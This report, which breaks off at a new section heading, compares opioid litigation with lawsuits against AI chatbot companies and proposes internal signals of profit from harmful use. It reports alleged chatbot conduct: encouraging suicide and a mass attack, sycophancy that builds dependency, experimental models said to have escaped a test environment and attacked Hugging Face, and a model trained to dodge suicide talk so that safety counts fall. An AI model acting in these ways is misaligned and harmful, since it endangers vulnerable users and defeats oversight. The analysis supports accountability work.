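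The required sample size also depends on whom the researchers survey. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a simple comparison needs about 16 ÷ d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 among companion users would require about 1,600 people per group. If only one teenager in ten used companions and the survey covered all teenagers, the average effect would shrink to 0.01 and each group would need about 160,000 people. The design above needs more people than this rule suggests, because it compares four groups and because teenagers in the same state share many influences.

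A government can plan for this in advance, as Australia did. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* describes the evaluation the government arranged for its social media age limit. The evaluation surveyed more than 4,000 children and their parents before the law took effect and again three months later, with further rounds planned for up to two years. But the law applies nationwide, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

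AI companies could get better answers more easily, because their A/B tests already assign versions at random. A company could ask users of each version about their sleep, loneliness and time with friends a few months later, and look separately at those who had been struggling at the start. It would have to keep users on their assigned versions for those months, whereas Meta compared each new version of its characters for only a week. To test the effect of heavy use itself, the company could offer break reminders to a random half of its heaviest users and compare everyone in both halves, including those who ignored the reminders.

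## What courts have accepted and rejected

Researchers who study chatbots mostly measure average effects, but a court hearing a wrongful death suit has to decide what happened to one person. When a state sues, the court may be able to leave that question aside and ask whether the company misled the public. Plaintiffs in the opioid cases relied mainly on claims of deception, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, and plaintiffs are now trying all four against AI companies. None requires proof that a company profited from harmful use, so a win in court would not by itself establish premise 1 for AI.

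### The suits against AI companies

Everything in the third column of this table is an allegation.

| Suit | Filed | What the plaintiffs allege | Main legal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | A Character.AI chatbot drew a 14-year-old into a relationship that led to his suicide | Product liability, negligence, deceptive practices |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | ChatGPT validated a 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts | Wrongful death, product liability, negligence |
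| *Gavalas v. Google* | March 2026 | Gemini encouraged a user to commit a mass shooting and then suicide | Wrongful death |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | June 2026 | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was harmful | Deception, defective design, failure to warn, public nuisance |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI made false claims of safety and used sycophancy to build dependency | Deception and, in some states, privacy |
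| Texas v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | October 2026 | ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children | Consumer protection |
| California v. OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards | Public nuisance, unfair competition |

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims. At this stage a judge assumes the complaint is accurate and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI settled this case and four others in January 2026, according to The Next Web, so no jury weighed the evidence.

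Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT helped their son draft suicide notes instead of directing him to help. They also allege that OpenAI could block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use that technology for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

In February 2026, California judge Stephen Murphy combined *Raine* with similar suits from around the state in the order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One judge now handles the shared pretrial work, much as in the federal opioid litigation. The proceeding began with twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In *Case Update*, the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project trace the suits to GPT-4o.

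The coordinated ChatGPT cases are still at an early stage. In August the judge now in charge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Another judge declined to pause a separate federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Neither judge has found OpenAI responsible for a death.

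The complaint in *Gavalas* alleges that Gemini led a user to prepare a mass attack in Miami, which never took place. Bloomberg Law treats the case as a warning that a chatbot might one day contribute to harm large enough to bring mass litigation.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General of California alleges that experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The Attorney General blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. Growth here means building new models quickly, and the alleged attack had nothing to do with keeping users engaged. ABC News covered the suit on the day of filing in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

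The complaint also says OpenAI "recently admitted" to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's own words are not yet public, so the admission itself is still only alleged.

### Deception

Under a typical consumer protection law, a state must show that a company made claims likely to mislead ordinary customers about something that mattered to them. The state usually doesn't have to show that anyone was injured, so it avoids the hardest question in a wrongful death case.

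The most durable result against an opioid company was Purdue Frederick's admission in 2007 that it had marketed OxyContin with false claims. In 2019, after a 33-day trial without a jury, an Oklahoma judge found that Johnson & Johnson had run "false, misleading, and dangerous marketing campaigns" for opioids. But the state had dropped every claim except public nuisance. In *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of opioids and reversed the judgment, without holding that the marketing had been honest.

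The states suing OpenAI mainly allege deception. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe the main charge in the eight October suits as unfounded claims of safety, many of them directed at parents. The states cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and OpenAI's allegedly broken pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Texas also relies on consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, with penalties that could reach billions of dollars.

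The eight states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. This allegation is the closest to premise 4, but it fits awkwardly into a deception claim because a flattering answer may be bad for a user without being a false statement about ChatGPT. The states would need to find a public promise that the flattery contradicts.

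OpenAI's stated aim of "healthy engagement" might look misleading if its records showed that managers chose a version because it brought people back, while doubting that this was good for them. But a court could decide that "healthy" is too vague to be a factual claim. Purdue's claim that OxyContin was less addictive than other pain medicines was much easier to test.

### Defective design

In a design case, plaintiffs have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the product's dangers outweighed its benefits.

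Purdue eventually sold a version of OxyContin that was harder to crush, but the change would have made no difference to a patient who had always swallowed the tablets whole. Patients' histories varied in many such ways, and opioid plaintiffs who tried to bring product liability claims as a group had little success. A West Virginia appeals court was more receptive in 2024, when it held in *A.D.A. v. Johnson & Johnson* that a drugmaker could be a legal cause of harm even though doctors had prescribed its opioids and mothers had chosen to take them.

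The AI cases raise the preliminary question of whether a chatbot is a product, because product liability law developed around physical goods. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

The Raines' allegation about copyright filters is meant to show that a safer design was available. OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 may help other plaintiffs do the same. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Because their claim is tied to one version, they could compare it with the previous one, but they would still have to show that the older model would have answered their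 son differently and that the difference would have mattered.

Two social media verdicts have made design claims look more promising. In March 2026, juries awarded $375 million in New Mexico and $6 million in Los Angeles. Meta settled with state attorneys general that August. The Next Web credits both verdicts to the theory that a platform's design, rather than what users post, creates the harm. The verdicts are jury findings about products that depend on engagement and have no chemical effect, which makes them a useful link between opioids and chatbots.

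The Next Web's claim that the theory "transfers directly to AI" seems hasty, because a jury can consider endless scrolling without judging any particular post, whereas a chatbot's warmth and flattery consist of what it writes.

### Failure to warn

To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known about a danger, that it did not warn people adequately, and that a better warning would have changed what happened.

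A prescription drug company generally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. This made things difficult for early opioid plaintiffs, who had to show that the doctor would have prescribed differently if properly warned. Oklahoma argued in its nuisance claim that Johnson & Johnson had failed to warn of addiction. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma said that a duty "to warn of or to make safe" belongs to product liability.

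A chatbot company would have to warn the user or, if the user is a child, the parents. A delusional user might well ignore the warning. Parents may have a stronger argument, because they might have taken the chatbot away if they had known it could encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

These cases also depend on when a company knew about possible harm. In March 2025, OpenAI published a study with MIT that found a correlation between heavy use and worse outcomes, so it cannot easily deny having seen a warning sign by then. But a court would have to decide whether that correlation was enough to require a warning.

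### Public nuisance against opioid companies

Nuisance, the most ambitious of the four ideas, let governments sue over an epidemic as a whole, without proving how each resident had become addicted, and seek money to repair the damage. About 3,000 opioid suits relied on it by late 2021, according to Miller's *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* (2021).

Appeals courts have divided over whether it applies:

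| Court | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma Supreme Court, 2021 | Reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson | Nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling opioids |
| Ohio Supreme Court, 2024 | Barred the claim behind a $650 million judgment against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | A state law had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products |
| Federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, 2025 | Revived West Virginia claims against three distributors | The state defines nuisance broadly |
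| Maryland Supreme Court, 2026 | Rejected a county's claim, then erased a $152 million verdict for Baltimore | Dispensing opioids does not affect a right shared by the public |

The Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected the state's nuisance claim for three reasons. It held that a public right concerns something people share, such as air or water, and that many individual injuries do not add up to a violation of such a right. It also thought that a manufacturer usually loses control of a product after selling it, and that nuisance law could make a manufacturer liable forever. The facts probably did not help the state. Johnson & Johnson had sold only 3 percent of Oklahoma's prescription opioids, but the trial judge had ordered it to pay for a year's efforts against the harm from all of them. The state had wanted it to pay for twenty years, at about $9.3 billion.

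Ohio had already abolished older, judge-made product liability claims when its legislature added that a product liability claim "also includes" any public nuisance claim over a product's design, marketing or sale. Two counties that had won a judgment against the three pharmacy chains argued that this wording covered only suits for compensation, not their request for money to abate the epidemic. The Ohio Supreme Court disagreed, which put the judgment at risk, as ABC News reported in *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies in appeal*.

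The Maryland ruling, *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland*, came in a suit against pharmacies and companies that manage drug coverage for insurers. Booth (2026) wrote for the court that it would have refused to extend nuisance law even if the county had shown harm to a public right, because statutes already regulate opioids in detail. A month later, the court told a Baltimore judge to apply the ruling to the distributors McKesson and AmerisourceBergen, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore's $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026).

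Within a day of the March decision, the court also ruled against local governments in nuisance suits over fossil fuels. The law firm Dechert reads the two decisions as rejecting nuisance claims over the downstream effects of lawful business. Andre Davis, a former federal judge and Baltimore city solicitor, told The Daily Record (2026) that the decisions do not go quite that far and that courts will have to look at each case carefully.

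The best ruling for plaintiffs is the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025). To prove a nuisance in West Virginia, a government must show that the defendant unreasonably interfered with a public right, that the interference was a proximate cause of the injury, and that some remedy would abate the nuisance. Breaking a law is one way to act unreasonably. If the conduct was lawful, a judge weighs its usefulness against the harm.

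The distributors had a legal duty to watch for suspicious orders. AmerisourceBergen set each pharmacy's monthly limit at three times its average order over the previous four months. From 2007 to 2011, one local pharmacy exceeded its limit 775 times, and the company reported 16 of those orders to the DEA. All three distributors often raised pharmacies' limits. The trial judge found that they had complied with the law. The appeals court held that he had taken too narrow a view of their duties and sent the case back, without finding them liable.

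The court also held that a defendant can be ordered to pay for repairing the harm as well as to stop causing it. Huntington and Cabell County want about $2.5 billion for a fifteen-year programme of prevention, treatment and recovery. The trial judge may still cut that plan.

Nuisance claims achieved more than the divided rulings suggest. Newsday reported that most of the opioid suits ended in nationwide settlements that could be worth more than $50 billion, and it found no decisive trend among the cases that went to trial. Companies had to decide whether to settle before they knew how the appeals courts would rule.

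### Nuisance and chatbots

The Oklahoma Supreme Court's objection that Johnson & Johnson did not control its opioids after selling them is weak when applied to an AI company. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change it for every user overnight. The court's concern about endless liability is also weaker if the company can withdraw a model.

The objection about public rights is more serious. Harm to thousands of lonely or deluded users may still count as many private injuries rather than interference with a public right. California's claim about the Hugging Face attack may fit nuisance law better, since its alleged victims include people who depend on computer networks and may never have used ChatGPT.

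Plaintiffs who persuade a court that a chatbot is a product can bring design claims, but under the Ohio ruling, the same argument would defeat their nuisance claim in that state.

Regulation could help either side. Maryland's judges were reluctant to add nuisance law to the many existing opioid rules. Chatbots have far fewer rules, so that concern may matter less in chatbot cases. But the West Virginia governments relied on such rules to argue that the distributors had acted unlawfully. The new state laws on companion chatbots may give future plaintiffs a similar argument, at least for conduct after the laws take effect.

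### Choice and causation

Opioid companies argued that doctors, pharmacists and people who misused the drugs had made the decisions that led to the harm. Keenan explained that under West Virginia law, a negligent company remains responsible if it could reasonably have foreseen what others would do. To break the chain of causation, the company has to prove that someone else's act was the only proximate cause.

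An expert testified that the top 1 percent of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40 percent of opioid doses in a given year, and that distributors could have identified them from data available to them. One doctor prescribed more than 14 million doses over twenty years. A distributor that could see this would have difficulty arguing that the result was unforeseeable.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about users. In its November 2025 answer to the *Raine* complaint, it attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. No court has tested these claims. Plaintiffs will likely reply that OpenAI had the conversations on its own systems and could have recognised the danger. That reply is strongest where the log shows repeated signs of distress, and weak where the user said little before coming to harm.

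A company can foresee a harm without causing it, and overdose statistics show how hard it can be to prove the cause of one death. Alpert and colleagues estimated that overdose deaths in the states more exposed to OxyContin would have been 34 percent lower with triplicate programmes. If we knew nothing else about a death in those states, the chance that the extra exposure caused it would be roughly one in three. Civil courts normally require a probability above one half, and statistics alone can establish that only if the exposure more than doubled the risk. Every family might therefore lose, even though marketing had contributed to thousands of deaths.

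This is why suing over the whole epidemic appealed to governments. Chatbot plaintiffs have no comparable estimate for a population, but they often have better evidence about the individual than opioid plaintiffs did, because chat logs record the user's conversations with the product. A jury may find a chat log persuasive even though it isn't enough to prove what caused the harm.

### Section 230 and free speech

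To use Section 230, a chatbot company would have to argue that its chatbot's words came from someone else, such as the user who wrote the prompt or the people whose writing trained the model. The Next Web reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but it cites no ruling. *Garcia* does not settle the question, because Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case.

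Character.AI instead relied on the First Amendment, arguing that its chatbots' output was speech that its users had a right to receive. At that early stage of the case, Conway was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. The case settled before an appeals court could consider the question, so her ruling is little more than an encouraging sign for plaintiffs.

The free speech defence will probably be strongest against claims about sycophancy. A court can require age checks or a break after two hours without judging anything a chatbot writes, but punishing a company because its chatbot agreed with a user comes much closer to punishing speech. Plaintiffs may do better if they challenge the company's decision to train or select a model for return visits and use the flattering answers as evidence of that decision's effects. They would need the company's records of how it made the decision.

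State deception claims largely avoid the Section 230 and First Amendment defences. Section 230 does not protect a company's own statements, such as OpenAI telling parents that ChatGPT is safe, and the First Amendment gives little protection to false advertising. OpenAI could still argue that its claims were true or too vague to mislead anyone.

AI companies may also argue that federal law overrides state claims. Opioid companies considered this one of their stronger defences, but according to Bloomberg Law it had little success.

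## Internal signals that a company is gaining from harmful use

Plaintiffs usually learn how a company chose its product only through discovery, which may come years after the harm. Premise 5 is that outsiders could detect the problem much sooner if they saw the right records. An AI company produces far more records than anyone could read, so this works only if outsiders know which ones to ask for.

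A company can receive a useful signal before the harm is public. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This was weeks before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew and months before the lawsuits.

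It should also be hard to fake. Any company can say it cares about its users, but it may lose customers if it withdraws a product they love. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from users who were attached to it. That is some evidence in the company's favour, though it probably lost little by doing so. Only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people.

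Finally, a useful signal helps to show whether a company is gaining from use that benefits people or from use that harms them. Total use does not show this. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, over time. One would expect that of a useful tool, but also of one that some people struggled to stop using.

### Seven candidates

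Each signal in this table has a counterpart in the opioid record. None of them is proof on its own.

| Signal | Opioid counterpart | Form in an AI company | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What bonuses and team targets reward | Purdue's bonuses for prescription volume | Pay, reviews or goals based on daily users or time spent | Work out how much pay depends on use and how much on users' wellbeing | Growth targets are also normal for products that help people |
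| Share of growth from the heaviest users | Purdue's table of prescribers by decile | A small group supplies most of the extra hours or visits | Compare the full range of use under the old and new versions | The heaviest users may be programmers at work |
| Launches over safety objections | Sales visits to doctors whom staff had reported | A release that testers or safety staff opposed | Log each objection before launch, with its grounds and outcome | Staff who expect to lose may stop objecting |
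| Safety features rejected because they lowered retention | Purdue's campaign to win back sales after the safer pill | Managers drop a break reminder or age check after an A/B test | List every feature tested, with its effect on harm and on use | The feature may not have worked |
| Research stopped or renamed | The shelved third phase of McKinsey's abuse project | Managers cancel, narrow or retitle a wellbeing study | Register studies in advance and record who stopped them, when and why | Some studies deserve to be stopped |
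| Complaints and crisis conversations per million users | Reports to Purdue about suspicious doctors | Reports from users and families, and chats that show signs of crisis | Count with a fixed method, by version and by amount of use | Better detection raises the count |
| Commercial estimates kept out of documents | The returns Practice Fusion left out of its proposal | A launch file with no forecast of revenue or retention | Compare the file with analysts' spreadsheets and interview those who decided | Hurried decisions often leave no paper |

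### What an average leaves out

Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each spend 30 minutes a day on it. The company releases a new version, which makes no difference to 95 percent of them. The other 5 percent go from 30 minutes to 90. (All these figures are invented.)

new average = 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 90 = 33 minutes

| Group | Users | Minutes a day before | Minutes a day after | Extra minutes in total |
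|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 950,000 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Changed | 50,000 | 30 | 90 | 3,000,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 30 | 33 | 3,000,000 |

On a dashboard of averages, managers would see use rise by 10 percent with no change in the number of daily users, and might conclude that people liked the new version a little more. Only a breakdown by user would show that the typical person's use hadn't changed and that the whole gain came from one user in twenty. Those 50,000 people would now account for about 14 percent of all time spent on the product, up from 5 percent.

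Real usage varies from week to week, so a company can't just pick out the people whose use rose most, because some of them would have had a busy week with either version. In an A/B test, it can instead rank the users of each version from lightest to heaviest and compare the two groups at each percentile. In the example, the groups would match up to the 95th percentile and differ by an hour above it. To find out who the heavy users are, the company would have to divide both groups by something it recorded before the test, such as age or earlier signs of distress.

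The company still couldn't tell from the breakdown whether the 50,000 were worse off, but it would know whom to ask. It would also have a safety reason to look at them first, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

### Pay and staffing at Meta

The fullest public evidence about pay comes from social media. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, worked on user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In August 2026, testifying for four states suing Meta, he told a jury in Oakland, California, that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on how many users the products had and how long those users stayed. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t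 tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*).

The lack of a target for reducing harmful use can be as informative as a bad target. Béjar testified that his own research had found tens of thousands of children under 13 on Instagram, although Meta's rules bar them, and that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for finding them. He said Meta did have very sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts.

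Staffing is another costly signal. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that Meta moved nine employees to a wellbeing team in 2019 in response to concerns about users' bad experiences. Béjar called the team "tragically understaffed", according to California Insider. He testified in New Mexico's suit against Meta that competition with TikTok led the company to focus more on growth after 2019 (Albuquerque Journal's *Former Meta safety engineer testifies in Santa Fe trial*).

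Béjar testified under oath about problems he had worked on himself, but he is also a long-standing critic of Meta. Under cross-examination in Oakland, he agreed that his colleagues had been well qualified and that none of the risks they worked on had been solved (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). Meta's lawyer seemed to suggest that the problems were hard rather than neglected. A week after his testimony, before the jury could decide between the two accounts, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, admitting no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026).

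Pay formulas would settle part of this dispute more reliably than testimony. A bonus plan is in writing from the first day, and a company can't easily fake it because employees will work towards whatever it pays for.

### Objections and rejected features

Instagram introduced its "Take a Break" tool in 2021. Users had to switch it on and could dismiss the reminder with a tap. Béjar called it "designed to fail" and likened it to a car airbag that works only if the driver switches it on before each trip. When the states' lawyer later pressed Mosseri on how few young people used the tool, he objected to the emphasis on that number (Fortune (2026)).

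He had a point, because low use of an optional feature may mean that the company hid it or that few people wanted it. An experiment could show which. If Instagram switched the reminder on for a random half of teenagers, it would learn how many kept it, whether they slept better, and how much less time they spent on the app. If a company ran this test, found a benefit, and left the feature off because use fell, that would be a very clear signal that it was gaining from harmful use.

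AI companies give up more for some safety features than for others. OpenAI tested summaries that help ChatGPT recognise danger building up over time, and reported that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. The summaries may well protect people, but adopting them is weak evidence of the company's priorities, because OpenAI gave up nothing that users wanted.

Some of Meta's safety staff objected to the company building chatbots for companionship, including romantic and sexual conversations, according to internal messages in the New Mexico case reported by the broadcaster DZRH. Meta released the chatbots in early 2024. One employee later wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision" (Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*).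 Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The state's filing contains no messages written by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the employee's sentence gives no reason for the decision. The employee's account is therefore evidence that Meta overrode an objection, but not that it did so to keep users coming back.

Objections can also succeed. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. Its council of wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and its age detection system was classifying about 12 percent of minors as adults. The company postponed the launch indefinitely, though in March 2026 it still intended to go ahead (The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*). Outsiders can learn more by comparing how often serious objections change a company's decisions with how often the company overrides them because of good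 test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. If they counted only objections, the adult mode case would count against OpenAI even though the company postponed the launch.

### Research that stopped

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts suing Meta allege that the company then called off further work and dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about Facebook, although one staff researcher insisted that the effect on social comparison was causal. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. Both accounts are in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

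Meta's explanation has some merit. People who take a week off Facebook know they have done so, and if they have read that it makes people unhappy, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. But the company would have known about this weakness before it collected any data. The weakness is a believable reason for stopping if Meta's researchers raised it at the planning stage, but much less so if it first appears in the record after the results. An outsider could check the dates without judging the science.

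Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, described subtler interference to the US Senate. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), he wrote that company lawyers reviewed sensitive studies at every stage. They told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the answer, and that others had to collect less incriminating data. He also wrote that a research director told him Meta did not invest more in accurate age data because it would probably then have to remove many accounts, and engagement would fall. If that conversation happened as he describes, it closely fits the definition of an internal signal.

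Meta denies that its lawyers edited results and says it approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in virtual reality after 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and other whistleblowers had done many of those studies, under the restrictions he was complaining about.

In 2021 Béjar helped oversee a Meta survey that asked nearly 238,000 Instagram users about bad experiences. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, about a third had witnessed bullying, one in ten had experienced it, and one in five had seen sexual images, according to Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research*. Meta's lawyers challenged the survey's credibility in court. Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether Meta gained from the harm. To find out, Meta would have had to compare the answers with how long each person used the app and which version they were using.

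### OpenAI's counts of users in distress

Until 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. That October the company published its first estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Per million weekly users | Share of messages |
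|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.03% |

Platformer calculated that these shares came to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million of the more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week. Some people belong in more than one row. The message figure for suicide covers a wider range of signs than the user figure, including implicit ones.

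OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to count. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 of a million users are in crisis. A detector catches 450 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. The company would report roughly 1,450 cases. If its engineers then halved the false alarms, the count would fall to about 950, even though just as many users were in crisis. OpenAI also cautions that its future figures may not be comparable with its current ones.

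The counts also can't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress, and some of those 1.2 million people may have found help through it. The company could get closer to an answer by comparing versions in an A/B test. As a rule of thumb, a test for a rare event needs about 16 × p ÷ δ² people per group, where p is the usual rate and δ is the change to be detected. Detecting a rise from 0.15 to 0.165 percent in the share of users showing suicidal intent would take about 1.1 million users per group, well under 1 percent of OpenAI's weekly total.

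In April 2025 OpenAI wasn't looking for conversations of this kind, so it could not tell whether the version that brought people back each day also produced more of them. It had warnings, though. Years before, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested an earlier model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

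A more recent signal comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee shared with The New York Times, which reported on it in November 2026. According to the summary in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), people seek life advice in about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the chatbot's relationship advice can inflame emotions, so the company knew of a possible harm in about 7 percent of conversations, a far larger share than any in the October figures. This would bear on premise 1 only if people whose quarrels got worse also came back more often, which OpenAI could check in its own logs.

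### When a signal becomes a target

A measure often loses its value once people have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If regulators ranked chatbots by crisis conversations per million users, the easiest way for a company to improve its ranking would be to narrow the definition of a crisis. It could also train its model to change the subject when someone mentioned suicide. Users would stop bringing it up, and the count would fall even though the danger remained.

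OpenAI's safety scores are open to a milder version of this. An automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms rated the October version of GPT-5 as 92 percent compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, up from 27 percent for the August version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50 to 97 percent. OpenAI defined good behaviour, trained the model towards it and designed the test. Clinicians who rated answers independently found a smaller improvement over GPT-4o, with 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a score of 97 percent can't mean that experts would approve of nearly every answer.

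The objection is serious, but it applies much more to some signals than to others. Counts of safety studies, safety features or flagged conversations are easy to improve without helping anyone. Figures on how much each person uses the product are harder to manipulate, because the company needs accurate usage data to plan its computing capacity and sell advertising. It also helps to pair measures so that manipulating one tends to make another worse. A company that trained its chatbot to avoid the subject of suicide would lower its count of crisis conversations, but a survey of a random sample of users would still find people in distress, and some would complain that the chatbot had brushed them off.

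### Reasons not to measure

Companies may also respond by measuring less. In 2021, after The Wall Street Journal reported on Meta's research into teenage girls and Instagram, Zuckerberg wrote to two senior colleagues that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked surprisingly well. He also wrote that Meta drew more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made the problem look worse on its platforms (9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*). Meta's managers discussed outsourcing sensitive studies and disbanding some of the research teams, but favoured centralising access to the studies (Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*).

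Zuckerberg's complaint was partly fair, because a company that looks for harm will find more of it than one that doesn't, and a jury sees only the findings of the company that looked. Another witness against Meta recalled feeling that addiction was "a dirty word" and a topic staff were not supposed to research.

Courts are now deciding how far lawyers may go in limiting such research. A company can normally keep conversations with its lawyers from the other side in a lawsuit, but this privilege has an exception for advice that the client uses to commit a crime or fraud. In a suit by the District of Columbia, Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to apply this exception to Meta. She wrote that its lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work in order to reduce the company's liability (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental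 Health*). Meta replied that it had not deleted or destroyed any findings (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, and judges disagree about when the exception applies. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in California held that it did not apply to certain Meta documents about the company's research on young users. In July an appeals court left Williams's ruling in place because it contained no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had asked the court to reverse it. The lobby's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for corporate lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Much legal advice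 about careful writing is harmless and stops engineers from exaggerating in emails, but such care can also keep evidence out of documents, as when Practice Fusion's staff kept the expected returns out of their proposal to Purdue.

A company can be liable for dangers it should have known about, even if it didn't. But that liability is distant and uncertain, while an unflattering study is an immediate problem for whoever commissioned it. The threat of lawsuits will therefore probably discourage some research, especially research a company can stop without hurting its business.

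The signals most likely to survive are the ones a company needs to run its business. It has to tell employees what earns a bonus, and it has to know who uses its product and how much. Purdue needed its table of prescribers, but not its study of why sales fell after 2010. OpenAI was tracking use of ChatGPT by early 2023, about two years before it began searching conversations for distress. Such a gap doesn't prove that a company was avoiding finding out about distress, but an outsider could have seen it in 2023 from just a list of what the company measured.

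## Audits and disclosure rules that would expose the pressure

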